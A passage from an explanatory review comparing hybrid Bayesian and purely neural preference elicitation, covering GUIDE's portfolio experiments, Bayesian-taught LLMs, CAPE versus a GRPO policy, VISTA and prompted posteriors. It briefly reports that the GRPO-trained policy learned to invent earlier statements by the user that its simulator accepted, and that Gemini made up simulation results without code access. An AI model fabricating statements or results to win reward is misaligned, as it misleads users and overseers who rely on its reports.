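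Suppose an investor's first message is, "I retire in five years and couldn't stand a big loss. And I don't want my money in oil companies." How the program can use this message depends partly on choices a developer made beforehand.

### Dimensions, particles and a survey

The program describes each portfolio by features such as risk level, volatility and fees, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The preference weights apply to broader dimensions, each of which combines several features. A loading $\lambda_{d,k}$ says how strongly feature $k$ counts towards dimension $d$, and in which direction. A portfolio with features $f$ then has a score on each dimension and a utility:

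$$\phi_d(f) = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_{d,k}\, f_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_{d,k}|}, \qquad U_w(f) = \sum_d \tilde w_d\,\phi_d(f)$$

Here $\tilde w_d$ is the weight on dimension $d$ after rescaling. One dimension has loadings of −1 on risk level, −0.9 on volatility, −0.6 on equities, 0.6 on bonds and 0.3 on liquidity. A cautious portfolio with values of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 on these features scores 0.03, and an aggressive one with 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 scores −0.55. The paper calls this dimension "risk tolerance", but "safety" would be a clearer name because a high weight on it favours low-risk portfolios.

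The belief consists of 200 particles, each with one weight per dimension. Weights cannot be negative, and each has an exponential prior, which is highest at zero and has a long tail. The prior therefore does not penalize a particle for giving a dimension zero weight. But the program cannot assign a negative weight on safety to an investor who enjoys risk, so it can represent her taste only if another dimension rewards risk.

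Each answer $y$ to a question $q$ changes the logarithm of every particle's probability, $\ell_i$, by the same rule:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + \log P(y \mid w^{(i)}, q)$$

The weights $w^{(i)}$ stay fixed until the program resamples the particles and shifts the copies, as described earlier.

Tiwari and colleagues built the population prior from the investor survey of the 2024 National Financial Capability Study. ILASP, a rule-learning program, searches the survey for groups that include at least 5% of respondents and differ from the population mean by at least 10 points out of 100. For example, if investors aged 55 or over score 12 points below the mean on planning horizon, and 80% of them are below it, ILASP produces a rule that older investors have shorter horizons, with a confidence of 0.8. The developer sees each rule as an English sentence and can accept, edit or drop it. GUIDE applies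 these priors only after it has looked for the investor's own dimensions, so that population averages do not influence the search.

The printed signs for "risk tolerance" conflict. In the survey, willingness to take risks raises the weight on this dimension, but a higher weight favours safer portfolios. The code presumably reverses one of the signs, since otherwise the prior would favour safer portfolios for investors who are willing to take risks.

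### From the first message to the particles

When the message arrives, one call to a language model scores it on every dimension in use. Scores can be positive or negative, so a message can count for or against a dimension. The investor's fear of a big loss might score 0.9 on safety and close to zero on everything else.

The program converts the list of scores, $a$, into a quasi-likelihood. The paper describes the conversion in words: it normalises the scores, centres the update on the prior, limits its size and sets its strength by the length of the list, $\lVert a\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_d a_d^2}$. One formula that would fit this description is

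$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + c\,\lVert a\rVert\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{a}{\lVert a\rVert}\cdot\left(w^{(i)} - \bar w\right)\right)$$

where $\bar w$ is the prior mean and $c$ is a constant. With $c$ and the prior mean both at 1, a score of 0.9 on safety alone would favour a particle with a safety weight of 1.5 over one with 0.5 by 2.3 to 1.

Because length is the measure of strength, a vague message that touches on everything can count for as much as a firm statement about one thing. For example, ten scores of 0.3 have the same length as a single score of 0.95. The limit stops any single message from determining the outcome, but three messages making the same point would still count three times.

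Tiwari and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, this is "a novel form of parametric Bayesian inference driven by natural language". That claim is too broad, because QuickLAP, which Abi Nader and colleagues described ten months earlier, already updated preference weights from free-form speech in much the same way. Lin and colleagues had also inferred weights from people's own words in 2022.

An even earlier precedent is Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*. In their game, one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and a second player, who knew what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after each round. The program reduced a message to a sentiment $s$ and a list of the features it was about, $f$. For example, "I think Yellow is bad" became −16 on yellow. It then treated the sentiment as a noisy measurement of the weights:

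$$s \sim \mathcal{N}(f \cdot w,\; \sigma^2)$$

The best version of the program learned from live human teachers nearly as well as a human player did.

The GUIDE paper cites none of these three. Its contribution is narrower than the claim but still useful. Free text, comparisons and answers to questions about rules all update the same particles. GUIDE can also learn from a message alone, whereas QuickLAP was tested only on speech that came with a physical correction.

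### New dimensions and firm limits

The remark about oil companies fits none of the starting dimensions. The call that scores the message also returns such unmatched remarks as hints, and the language model can use them to propose a new dimension, perhaps "sustainability", with its own loadings. The program accepts the dimension if it uses features that the portfolios have, covers a feature or direction that no existing dimension covers, and doesn't combine features that conflict strongly. If the portfolio data contain nothing about oil or sustainability, the program rejects the proposal, however clearly the investor expressed the preference.

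The program gives each new dimension a prior scale taken from existing dimensions with similar features. Adding the dimension doesn't change the ratios between the older weights. The program also keeps a separate confidence in each dimension, which rises when the investor confirms that the dimension matters and falls when she denies it.

For at least the first two turns, the program asks only about dimensions. It moves on to refining the weights when the best such question has a negligible EIG, when the EIG stops changing, or when the program reaches a limit set by the developer. While refining the weights, it keeps looking for new dimensions in the background and returns to the discovery phase if it finds one.

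A weight on sustainability still cannot express "no oil at all", because a high enough return could outweigh it. GUIDE handles such statements with rules. A hard rule removes every portfolio that breaks it from the final choice. A soft rule makes conflicting particles less likely:

$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i - 2\,c_r\,v_i$$

Here $c_r$ is the program's confidence in the rule and $v_i$ is how badly particle $i$ violates it. With a confidence of 0.8 and a violation of 0.5, the particle's probability before rescaling falls to 45% of its previous value. The program can turn a soft rule into a hard one when the evidence is strong enough, and can weaken a hard rule if the investor keeps choosing portfolios that break it.

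### Comparing unlike questions

In the refinement phase, three types of question compete. The program can ask the investor to choose between two portfolios, ask whether a limit is absolute, or ask which of two dimensions matters more. It needs a common scale to compare them, so it looks at how each particle would rank the portfolios. The probability of a ranking $\sigma$ is the total probability of the particles that produce it, and the uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities:

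$$H = -\sum_\sigma P(\sigma)\log P(\sigma), \qquad \text{EIG}(q) = H - \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,H_y$$

The program reweights the particles to compute $H_y$, the entropy of the rankings after answer $y$. It then asks the question with the highest EIG, after some corrections.

Working with rankings instead of weights keeps the program from wasting questions on differences that would not change the order of the portfolios. But swapping the 60th and 61st portfolios counts as much as changing the recommendation. With 75 portfolios, most of the 200 particles will probably start with different rankings, so the entropy starts near its maximum of 7.6 bits and falls whenever the probability concentrates on a few particles.

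### Why raw EIG was not enough

Tiwari and colleagues found two problems with always asking the question with the highest EIG. Some types of question had a high EIG but rarely produced that much information, and some answers were so informative that they left too few particles for later updates.

The first problem is a general one. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that with a wrong likelihood, EIG can favour experiments that look highly informative but turn out not to be. According to *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), the information gained can differ a lot from the expected gain, and errors in the likelihood widen the difference. GUIDE is especially exposed because each question type has its own likelihood, so a type whose formula assumes unusually reliable answers will look better than the others.

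The correction for the second problem reduces the credit for answers that would use up the particles:

$$\text{EIG}_{\text{disc}}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,(H - H_y)\left(\frac{\text{ESS}_y}{\text{ESS}_{\text{now}}}\right)^2$$

$\text{ESS}_y$ is the effective sample size after answer $y$, and the program caps the ratio at 1. An answer that removes one bit of entropy but halves the effective sample size therefore counts as a quarter of a bit.

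To correct for questions that reduce entropy less than predicted, the program multiplies the result by a success score $s_T$ for each question type $T$. The score starts at 1. After each question of that type, it becomes the average of its old value and the latest outcome, which is 1 if entropy fell by more than 0.001 and 0 otherwise. Two failures in a row bring a new type's score down to 0.25. The rule is crude because even a tiny reduction can count as a full success. The program would also record a failure when a useful answer raises entropy by revealing a mistake in the leading hypothesis, as the "no" to the $150 question did in the flight example.

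A further multiplier, between 0.6 and 1.5, favours questions in regions where EIG is still rising. Tiwari and colleagues say that it only reorders questions that are already close, but a range that wide could reverse the order of two questions even when one scores more than twice as high as the other. The program also gives less priority to dimensions whose weights are already well known, and it forces a switch to another question type if one type makes up at least 75% of recent questions and entropy has almost stopped falling. The experiments did not test any of these corrections separately.

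### Stopping and recommending

The program checks whether to stop when the entropy of the rankings has stayed low and stable for several turns. It asks the user a few comparison questions, choosing those most likely to change its recommendation. If the recommendation stays the same, the session ends. Otherwise, the program adds the new answers to its evidence and continues asking questions.

The final choice is the portfolio with the highest expected utility among those that satisfy every hard rule:

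$$\hat x = \arg\max_{x\ \text{allowed}} \sum_i p_i\,U_{w^{(i)}}(x)$$

The investor also sees the runner-up, how the recommended portfolio differs from a baseline, and a confidence score based on the utility gap between the top two portfolios. In normal use, the program can create variations on a baseline portfolio in case the best choice lies between two listed ones. Tiwari and colleagues turned this feature off for the experiments so that every method chose from the same list.

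### The test on five simulated investors

A language model generated the list of 75 portfolios from public data on Fidelity and Vanguard model portfolios. The five simulated investors were an aggressive young investor, a balanced mid-career investor, a conservative retiree, one who cared about sustainability as well as returns, and one who wanted investments spread around the world. Each had hidden preference weights, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions on the investor's behalf without revealing the weights. Every method ran 50 times for 15 turns and recommended a portfolio after each turn.

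The comparison included OPEN (Handa and colleagues), PEBOL (Austin and colleagues), and three reduced versions of GUIDE. The table shows the mean regret over all five investors.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.541 | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.457 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.499 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only | 0.442 | 0.269 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.077 |
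| The same with survey priors | 0.444 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.126 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| The same with priors and discovery | 0.279 | 0.082 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Full GUIDE | 0.278 | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.081 |

At turn 5, full GUIDE had over 90% less regret than either older system. By turn 15, its regret had more than doubled, and it did slightly worse than its most basic version.

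### Which parts helped

Tiwari and colleagues credit the early lead to the combination of survey priors and the discovery of dimensions, but the table supports discovery much more clearly. Adding the priors alone raised regret slightly at every turn shown, from 0.442 to 0.444 at turn 1. Adding discovery as well cut regret at turn 1 to 0.279. Priors may still help once the right dimensions are in place, but this wasn't tested because no version had discovery without priors. They could hardly have affected regret at turn 1 in the full system, which applies them only after at least two turns of discovery.

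Discovery also changes what the program asks. Versions with discovery begin with questions about dimensions, while versions without it begin with a choice between two portfolios. Part of the gain could come from better opening questions rather than from the new dimensions.

Results for individual investors make the new dimensions a plausible explanation, though. Tiwari and colleagues measured efficiency by the share of initial regret that a method removed per turn, up to the turn with its lowest regret:

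$$\text{NRR} = \frac{R_1 - R_{\min}}{t_{\min}\,R_1}$$

Discovery raised this from 1.4% to 24.4% per turn for the investor interested in sustainability, and from 3.4% to 28.1% for the global investor. For the conservative retiree, whose concerns are more standard, it rose only from 6.3% to 7.5%.

The variety of question types, which the paper presents as a main strength, contributed little by comparison. It lowered regret by 0.011 at turn 3 and 0.004 at turn 5, then raised it. Full GUIDE scored better on the efficiency measure than the comparison-only version for four of the five investors. But this measure ignores everything after regret reaches its lowest point, so a method that finds a good portfolio at turn 4 and abandons it at turn 8 gets the same score as one that keeps it.

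### Why regret rose again

Tiwari and colleagues attribute the effect to competition between question types. Late in a session, a type of question that the program has not used recently can look informative under EIG, and the answer then disturbs a posterior that already fitted well. The effect was strongest for the aggressive young investor and the conservative retiree. They describe a trade-off in which the full system suits short conversations and the simpler one suits long ones.

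This explains the choice of question but not why regret rose. With accurate likelihoods, a pointless question would waste a turn but leave the recommendation about as good as before, so the program must have misread some of the answers or given them too much weight. Regret stayed at about 0.026 in the version that asked only for comparisons, so the most likely sources of the error are the two question types that only the full system uses at this stage. A mistaken hard rule could eliminate the best portfolio. A question about whether fees matter more than safety is hard to answer reliably without knowing how much of each is at stake.

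GUIDE's corrections may make things worse. Once the program has found the right portfolio, further comparisons barely reduce entropy, so their success score falls, while any untried question type keeps its initial score of 1. The forced change of type has the same weakness, because it responds to a lack of progress even when there is nothing left to learn.

Stopping early would avoid most of the damage. Tiwari and colleagues say their observations support the stopping rule, but they ran every method for all 15 turns and do not report when the rule would have ended each session. Stopping at turn 5 would have kept regret at 0.038, but stopping at turn 10 would have been too late.

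### How much of the lead is GUIDE's own

At turn 1, the most basic version of GUIDE has a regret of 0.442, against 0.678 for OPEN. This difference is more than half of the full system's lead. Tiwari and colleagues use the comparison to test whether dimensions based on real portfolio data work better than ones a language model invents. The source of the dimensions probably explains part of the difference, but the systems also differed in other ways.

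One difference between the systems is the language model. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while the new implementations of OPEN and PEBOL used GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano*. Opus 4.7 costs $5 and $25, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, which also reports a state-of-the-art score on a finance evaluation. GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.4% on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, while The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* gives 64.3% for Opus 4.7. Coding scores are only a rough guide to how well a model understands investors. But OPEN depends on its model to invent the features and assign them to every portfolio, so a weaker model could make its results much worse. Running all three systems on the same model would have settled whether it did.

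OPEN also used a less suitable description of the portfolios. It reduced each one to ten yes-or-no features, so a portfolio with moderate volatility could look the same as one with extreme volatility. Handa and colleagues' original prompt told the model to leave out features on which a person's preference would be obvious, and the new implementation likewise asked for "non-obvious" ones. Leaving them out makes sense for news topics. In investing, nearly everyone prefers low fees, but people differ in how much they would give up to get them, and OPEN may have had no feature for fees. It also learned only from comparisons, whereas GUIDE could use the investor's opening message.

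The hidden utilities favoured GUIDE as well. Each investor's utility was a weighted sum of portfolio features, and GUIDE's utility is a weighted sum of dimensions that are themselves weighted sums of those features. Once it had the right dimensions, it could represent these investors almost exactly. PEBOL keeps a separate belief about each portfolio, so it gained nothing from this structure. GUIDE can represent a preference for a middle value, such as an even split between equities and bonds, only if the developer has supplied a feature that peaks there.

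Tiwari and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini as prompted interviewers, each with either open questions or comparisons, and they show the results only as curves. GUIDE reached its lowest regret sooner for the aggressive young investor and the conservative retiree, and they call its performance on the other three investors "competitive". GUIDE's lead over the prompted models is much smaller than its lead over OPEN and PEBOL, which suggests that, for some of these investors, prompting a current model without an explicit posterior worked better than either of the older hybrid systems.

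## Comparison with purely neural elicitation

In purely neural elicitation, a language model or another network asks the questions, infers the user's preferences and makes recommendations, and no outside program applies Bayes' rule. Prompted models that kept no explicit posterior came close to matching GUIDE on three of its five simulated investors. A developer can also train a model to imitate a Bayesian program, train a questioning policy with rewards, or train a network to output a posterior directly. Each design represents uncertainty differently, which affects how the system can use it.

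### A prompted interviewer

The simplest design is GATE (generative active task elicitation), the prompted interviewer that Li and colleagues built on GPT-4 in 2023. After the interview, the model estimates the probability that the person would answer "yes" to each test item. Li and colleagues had 388 participants specify which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or what counts as a valid email address. Five minutes of questions often led to better predictions than a paragraph participants wrote about their own preferences, and participants found that answering questions took less effort.

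GATE's probabilities describe the person's next choice, not the reasons for it. Suppose the model gives a 50% chance that the traveller picks the cheap flight. It may have evidence that the traveller is balanced between price and time, or it may have no evidence of whether the traveller is price-minded or time-minded. The three-traveller table in the first section gives exactly 50% in both cases. Another question about the traveller's preferences would help only in the second case, but the two cases can't be distinguished from the probability of the choice alone.

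### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian assistant

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), later published in *Nature Communications*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues tested whether a model could be trained to update its beliefs. They used a simplified version of Lin and colleagues' flight game. Each simulated traveller has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of departure time, duration, stops and price. This gives 624 possible travellers, excluding the one who is indifferent to everything. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller wanted. The assistant asks no questions, so the task tests only inference.

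An exact Bayesian program can solve this task because it can list all 624 hypotheses. On new sets of flights, it was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Guessing would score 33%. Untuned language models scored between 37% and 58% after five rounds, and most hardly improved after the first. Neither prompting them to reason step by step nor giving them 30 rounds instead of five helped much. None of these models was trained to reason at length before answering.

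Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 conversations in two ways. One version of each model learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and the other learned from the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after five rounds. In every second row, an ordinary program picks the flight using the model's stated beliefs about the traveller's preferences.

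| Model and who picks the flight | Untuned | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, model picks | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 9B, program picks | 48% | 64% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B, model picks | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B, program picks | 47% | 66% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, model picks | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, program picks | 34% | 36% | 36% |

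Training a model to imitate the Bayesian program's guesses worked better than training it on the right answers. This makes sense because after one observed choice, the right answer usually doesn't follow from the evidence, so a model trained to give it learns to give answers the evidence doesn't support. The Bayesian program's guess always follows from what the model has seen.

The rows in which a program picks the flight are a small test of hybrid design. Letting the program choose helped most untuned models, including GPT-4.1 Mini (from 42% to 50%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (from 51% to 57%). It made all three Bayesian-trained models worse, and Qwen much worse. The benefit is therefore mainly for models without the Bayesian training, although Qiu and colleagues write that this approach generally performs better. The test also covers only the decision step of a hybrid system, since the language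 model still did all the updating.

### How far the training carries over

The fine-tuned models' training data covered all 624 kinds of traveller, though not the test flights, so the more interesting tests are on other tasks. On hotels, described by price and three new features, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% without any training on hotels. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, it rose from 54% to 73%. An exact Bayesian program would be hard to write for the shopping task because the possible preferences are too varied to list. The best argument for imitation is that a developer can build the Bayesian program for a task where that is easy, then use the model trained to imitate it on other tasks.

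The low scores of the untuned models are partly due to the simulated population. Google Research's summary of the study, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, notes that untuned models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. This is sensible for real travellers, but 40% of the simulated ones prefer expensive flights.

When 500 real people chose flights for themselves, the untuned models did well after one round but still didn't improve in later rounds. The models trained on the Bayesian program's guesses did improve, and Qiu and colleagues report that these models beat the program itself. The researchers attribute this to the models' greater robustness to noise, because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences.

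That explanation is reasonable, but the program was easy to beat. Its likelihood is 1 if a choice is the best one under a hypothesis and 0 otherwise, so one mistaken choice permanently eliminates the true preferences. Suppose the price-minded traveller from the first section picks the cheap flight three times and then the fast one by mistake. The Bradley–Terry formula still gives the price-minded hypothesis a probability of 58%. Qiu and colleagues' rule would eliminate both the price-minded and the time-minded traveller and assign the balanced one a probability of 100%. In most experiments the program also started with a uniform prior, while the language models had already learned that people tend to like low prices. The result therefore shows that a trained model can beat a Bayesian program with a bad likelihood, but not that it would beat one that allows for mistakes and uses a realistic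 prior.

### What the trained models believe

A model can recommend the same flights as a Bayesian program without representing anything like the program's beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026) examines the internals of Qiu and colleagues' models to check for such beliefs. The version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian program's guesses matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. When the first model disagreed with the program, it tended to favour the program's second choice, giving it an average probability of 52%, against 17% for the third.

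The researchers then trained probes, which are simple linear models that try to recover the Bayesian program's beliefs from the network's internal activations. The beliefs became readable in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses them, the researchers overwrote part of the activations with a pattern for a particular belief, such as a strong preference for low prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when the new belief called for it and stayed the same otherwise. The model trained on Bayesian guesses responded correctly 77% of the time. The model trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, close to chance, so it held some information about the traveller but largely did not use it.

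Feeding the decoded beliefs into the Bayesian program's utility formula gave a similar result. It raised agreement with the program by only two percentage points for the first model, to 86%, but by nine for the second, to 78%. The researchers conclude that the first model uses its beliefs about as well as it could, and that its remaining errors come from the beliefs themselves. They do not go as far as calling it a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

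A developer can use probes to inspect a neural elicitation system, but training them requires access to the model's activations and a supply of correct beliefs. Those beliefs come from an exact Bayesian program, so the method works most easily where the developer could have used that program instead. Asking the model for its beliefs is simpler but unreliable. The flight implied by an untuned model's stated beliefs matched its recommendation only 21% to 53% of the time. After training on Bayesian guesses, the match rose to 81% for Gemma and Llama but only 35% for Qwen.

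Another option is to train the model to write down its belief before it acts. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (November 2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B to do this using a Bayesian program that also chooses the questions. In the film task, a simulated viewer has hidden weights on eight attributes and compares ten pairs of films. The system then recommends one of 40 other films. On a scale where the viewer's favourite scores 100, the Bayesian program scored 92.9 and the trained Llama model scored 90.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model previously reported on this test, scored 84.3.

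A student network that learned only the program's questions and recommendations found the viewer's favourite film 8.5% of the time, compared with 34.5% for one that also wrote out its estimate of the weights and a score for each film. The first student's main weakness was inference. Giving it the program's questions hardly helped, but applying exact Bayesian inference to its own conversations recovered much of the difference. This supports leaving inference to a Bayesian program, as hybrid systems do, although the second student shows that a network can learn the inference too. Its written estimate for films gives an average weight for each attribute but no measure of spread, so a developer can read its best guess but not its uncertainty.

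This skill did not transfer to a task left out of training, whereas Qiu and colleagues' models transferred from flights to hotels and products. But hotels and products are much more like flights than the three tasks here (films, logic circuits and word puzzles) are like one another, and Qiu and colleagues' models never had to choose a question.

### Policies trained by reward

A questioning policy trained by reinforcement learning does not need an explicit belief about the user's preferences. It maps the conversation so far to the next question, and training reinforces conversations that end in a good result. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with their own system, CAPE, which an earlier version of the paper called Pep.

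The preferences in their experiments concern how an AI system should answer a question, for example whether a medical explanation should be formal, detailed or reassuring. The belief model considers up to 15 such criteria per problem, and a simulated user cares about only two to four of them. CAPE has two stages:

1. Before meeting the user, it learns from other people's complete profiles how preferences go together. People who dislike a conversational tone, for instance, may tend to want formal definitions.
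2. With the user, it asks about one criterion at a time, updates its belief with Bayes' rule and predicts all the other criteria from the answers.

The version tested was a Bayesian linear regression with about 12,000 parameters. The competing policy was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Both methods used five questions, and GPT-4.1 then wrote the final answer from the predicted preferences. In the table, a score of 0 corresponds to an answer written without any information about the user, and 100 to one written with the user's full profile. The last two columns show how often two users who answered a question differently got different next questions.

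| Subject | No questions, average user's preferences | GRPO | CAPE | GRPO adapts | CAPE adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 73.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 | 21% | 49% |
| Mathematics | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.1 | 0% | 39% |
| Social reasoning | 82.1 | 71.3 | 87.3 | 28% | 62% |
| Common sense | 72.4 | 55.2 | 78.2 | 22% | 43% |

On mathematics, the trained policy asked every user the same questions. Elsewhere it sometimes adapted, but in one medical example it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, none of which concerned anything they cared about. Bose and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which arrives only at the end of the conversation and doesn't show which question was useful. The policy can then easily learn a fixed sequence that suits the average user. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that the number of training conversations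 needed grows exponentially with the number of questions, while the amount of data needed to learn the correlations does not depend on the number of questions.

When the simulated user was more cooperative, the policy also learned to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them.

Fixed questions are probably not the main reason the GRPO policy lost. In a separate test, CAPE's adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between the average-user baseline and full knowledge of the user, and random questions closed 21%, so most of CAPE's advantage comes from what it infers from the answers. The average-user baseline scores 75.5 on average over the four subjects without asking any questions. CAPE scores 80.8 after five questions, and the GRPO policy scores 68.5, which is below the baseline.

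This is good evidence for keeping an explicit belief, but weaker evidence for hybrid elicitation as a whole. Users gave structured answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5, so no language model had to turn free text into a likelihood. CAPE also needs complete profiles from many other people.

### A network that outputs its own posterior

VISTA, which Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, describe, is a borderline case. A neural network called an encoder reads a person's survey answers and outputs a bell curve over each of 32 hidden numbers that summarise the person's values:

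$$q(z \mid D) = \mathcal{N}\left(\mu(D),\ \text{diag}\,\sigma^2(D)\right)$$

Here $D$ is the set of answers so far, $\mu$ is the network's estimate of the 32 numbers $z$, and $\sigma$ is its uncertainty about each. After each answer, the encoder processes the whole set again and produces a new posterior in one pass. A second network turns the estimate into a small adjustment to a language model's internal activations, which pushes the model towards the person's likely answers.

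Like a hybrid system, VISTA has an explicit probability distribution and uses it to choose questions. It draws 64 samples of $z$ and asks the question whose answer should reveal most about the person's answers to other questions. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the first was expected to reveal. But the network has learned to approximate the posterior from data instead of multiplying a prior by a likelihood, so the accuracy of the posterior depends on how well the network was trained.

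Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on British and American respondents to the World Values Survey. VISTA stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the accuracy gained from using all of a person's recorded answers. Standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. With all the answers available, VISTA predicted other answers 2.6 points more accurately than a language model with the same answers in its prompt. The two were about equally accurate on a second survey with a different population.

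The 32 numbers have no names, so nobody can correct one as they could correct a weight on price. However, Xu and colleagues found that the main direction in which VISTA adjusts the language model corresponds to a recognisable axis of values, and that people's positions on it correlated at 0.73 with their actual answers. The adjustment uses only $\mu$, so the uncertainty affects which questions VISTA asks but not how strongly it steers the answer. Like CAPE, VISTA learns from fixed answers rather than from conversation.

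### The case against an outside program

The most serious challenge to hybrid elicitation is that newer models may be able to do the updating themselves. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026) tests this with invented proteins, so that a model can't rely on memory. The model is given a prior over eight kinds of protein, the exact probability distributions of measurements for each kind, and some experimental results, and has to work out the posterior.

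Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein in a four-protein example a probability of 0.643, when the correct value was 0.967. The models without reasoning used such inaccurate probabilities to choose experiments, which left them at least 30 percentage points behind an exact Bayesian program. With reasoning, Gemma got the example exactly right and matched the program over full runs, but it also used thousands of extra tokens to recheck answers that were already correct.

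A harder version had no exact formula for the likelihoods, so the model had to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but without the ability to run code it made up the simulation's results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation.

| Invented protein | Gemini, reasoning only | Gemini, reasoning and code | Reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
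| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

The researchers also rebuilt BED-LLM and compared it with a single prompt on 20 Questions. The prompt told a reasoning model to list up to ten animals that fitted the answers, think of up to ten questions, estimate the information gain of each, and ask the best one. With three current open-weight models, the prompt matched BED-LLM and sometimes beat it. The researchers conclude that it may no longer be necessary to strictly control belief updating from outside the model.

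Another of their findings counts against hybrids more directly. They asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election and a Democrat not winning it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. For the election, Gemini gave 50% and 55%. When the chat included the model's earlier answers, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma. The test counts any violation, however small. Many hybrid systems make a separate call for each hypothesis, and inconsistencies were most common with separate calls.

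These results remove one reason for hybrid elicitation, which is that language models can't be trusted with the arithmetic. But the arithmetic was always easier than setting the likelihoods, which the prompt supplies in the protein world. In a conversation with a traveller, a person or a model has to estimate how likely a price-minded traveller is to say "I'll pay more to be home by dinner". The animal game doesn't test this either, since whether an animal can swim is mostly a matter of fact. Nobody has yet repeated the comparison on people's preferences.

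The prompt that matched BED-LLM itself described a Bayesian procedure in words, and a model that writes and runs a simulation is doing the calculation back in a program. The researchers still favour keeping explicit beliefs, but in a looser arrangement. The model does the updating with reasoning and tools, while the system records the current belief so that it stays consistent between conversations and people can inspect it.

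### Who should keep the belief

In their ICML 2026 position paper, Papamarkou and colleagues also propose that an outside controller do the updating. They argue that a language model doesn't have to be Bayesian as long as the program that decides what to do next is, partly because a model's uncertainty about words differs from its uncertainty about the task. A model can predict the start of its next sentence with near certainty and still be very uncertain about which flight the traveller would prefer. A separate belief about the traveller also stays the same size however long the conversation gets, and the program can use it to decide whether another question is worth asking.

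Papamarkou and colleagues present an argument without experiments. They concede that prompting works well when tasks are short, the stakes are low and mistakes are easy to correct, as when booking one refundable flight, and that there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds it back. They expect a Bayesian controller to matter more as tasks get longer and mistakes more serious, as with an assistant that manages someone's savings for years.

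The two papers agree on keeping an explicit belief but disagree about what should update it. The best choice may depend on the model. Small models without reasoning clearly benefit from outside help. For a current reasoning model, a developer would do better to test both versions on the same conversations than to assume either is better.

Most direct comparisons so far involve older or smaller models. As earlier sections described, BOND formed better beliefs than a prompted 70B model, and REVOIR outperformed a fine-tuned policy in the breakfast task. In the table below, a dagger (†) marks results from tests that ran the designs on the same task. Other entries come from separate studies or follow from how the systems work.

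| | Explicit posterior outside the model | Prompted model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% on simulated flights†; 92.9 on films† | 37–58% on flights without reasoning†; level with BED-LLM on animals with reasoning† | 68–76% on flights†; 90.0 on films†; better than a Bayesian program that allows no mistakes on real people's choices† |
| Calibration (Brier score in the bargaining game, lower is better) | 0.085† | 0.194, from a 70B model's votes† | 0.114, but overconfident† |
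| Language model calls | From 2 to over 1,000 per turn; none for CAPE's updates | One per turn, sometimes with thousands of reasoning tokens | One per turn; 39 seconds per game of 20 Questions, against 2,376 for BED-LLM† |
| Adapting to the person's answers | Next question changes 39–62% of the time (CAPE)† | 17–29%† | 0–28% after reinforcement learning† |
| Adapting to a new subject | Needs new features or hypotheses, and often a new prior | Needs a new prompt | Worked from flights to hotels and shopping; failed between films, circuits and word puzzles |
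| Inspectability | People can read the probabilities, and correct the weights if they have names | Stated beliefs often disagree with the model's own recommendations | Needs probes or written beliefs, which may not determine the choice |

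## Wrong features, unreliable answers and simulated users

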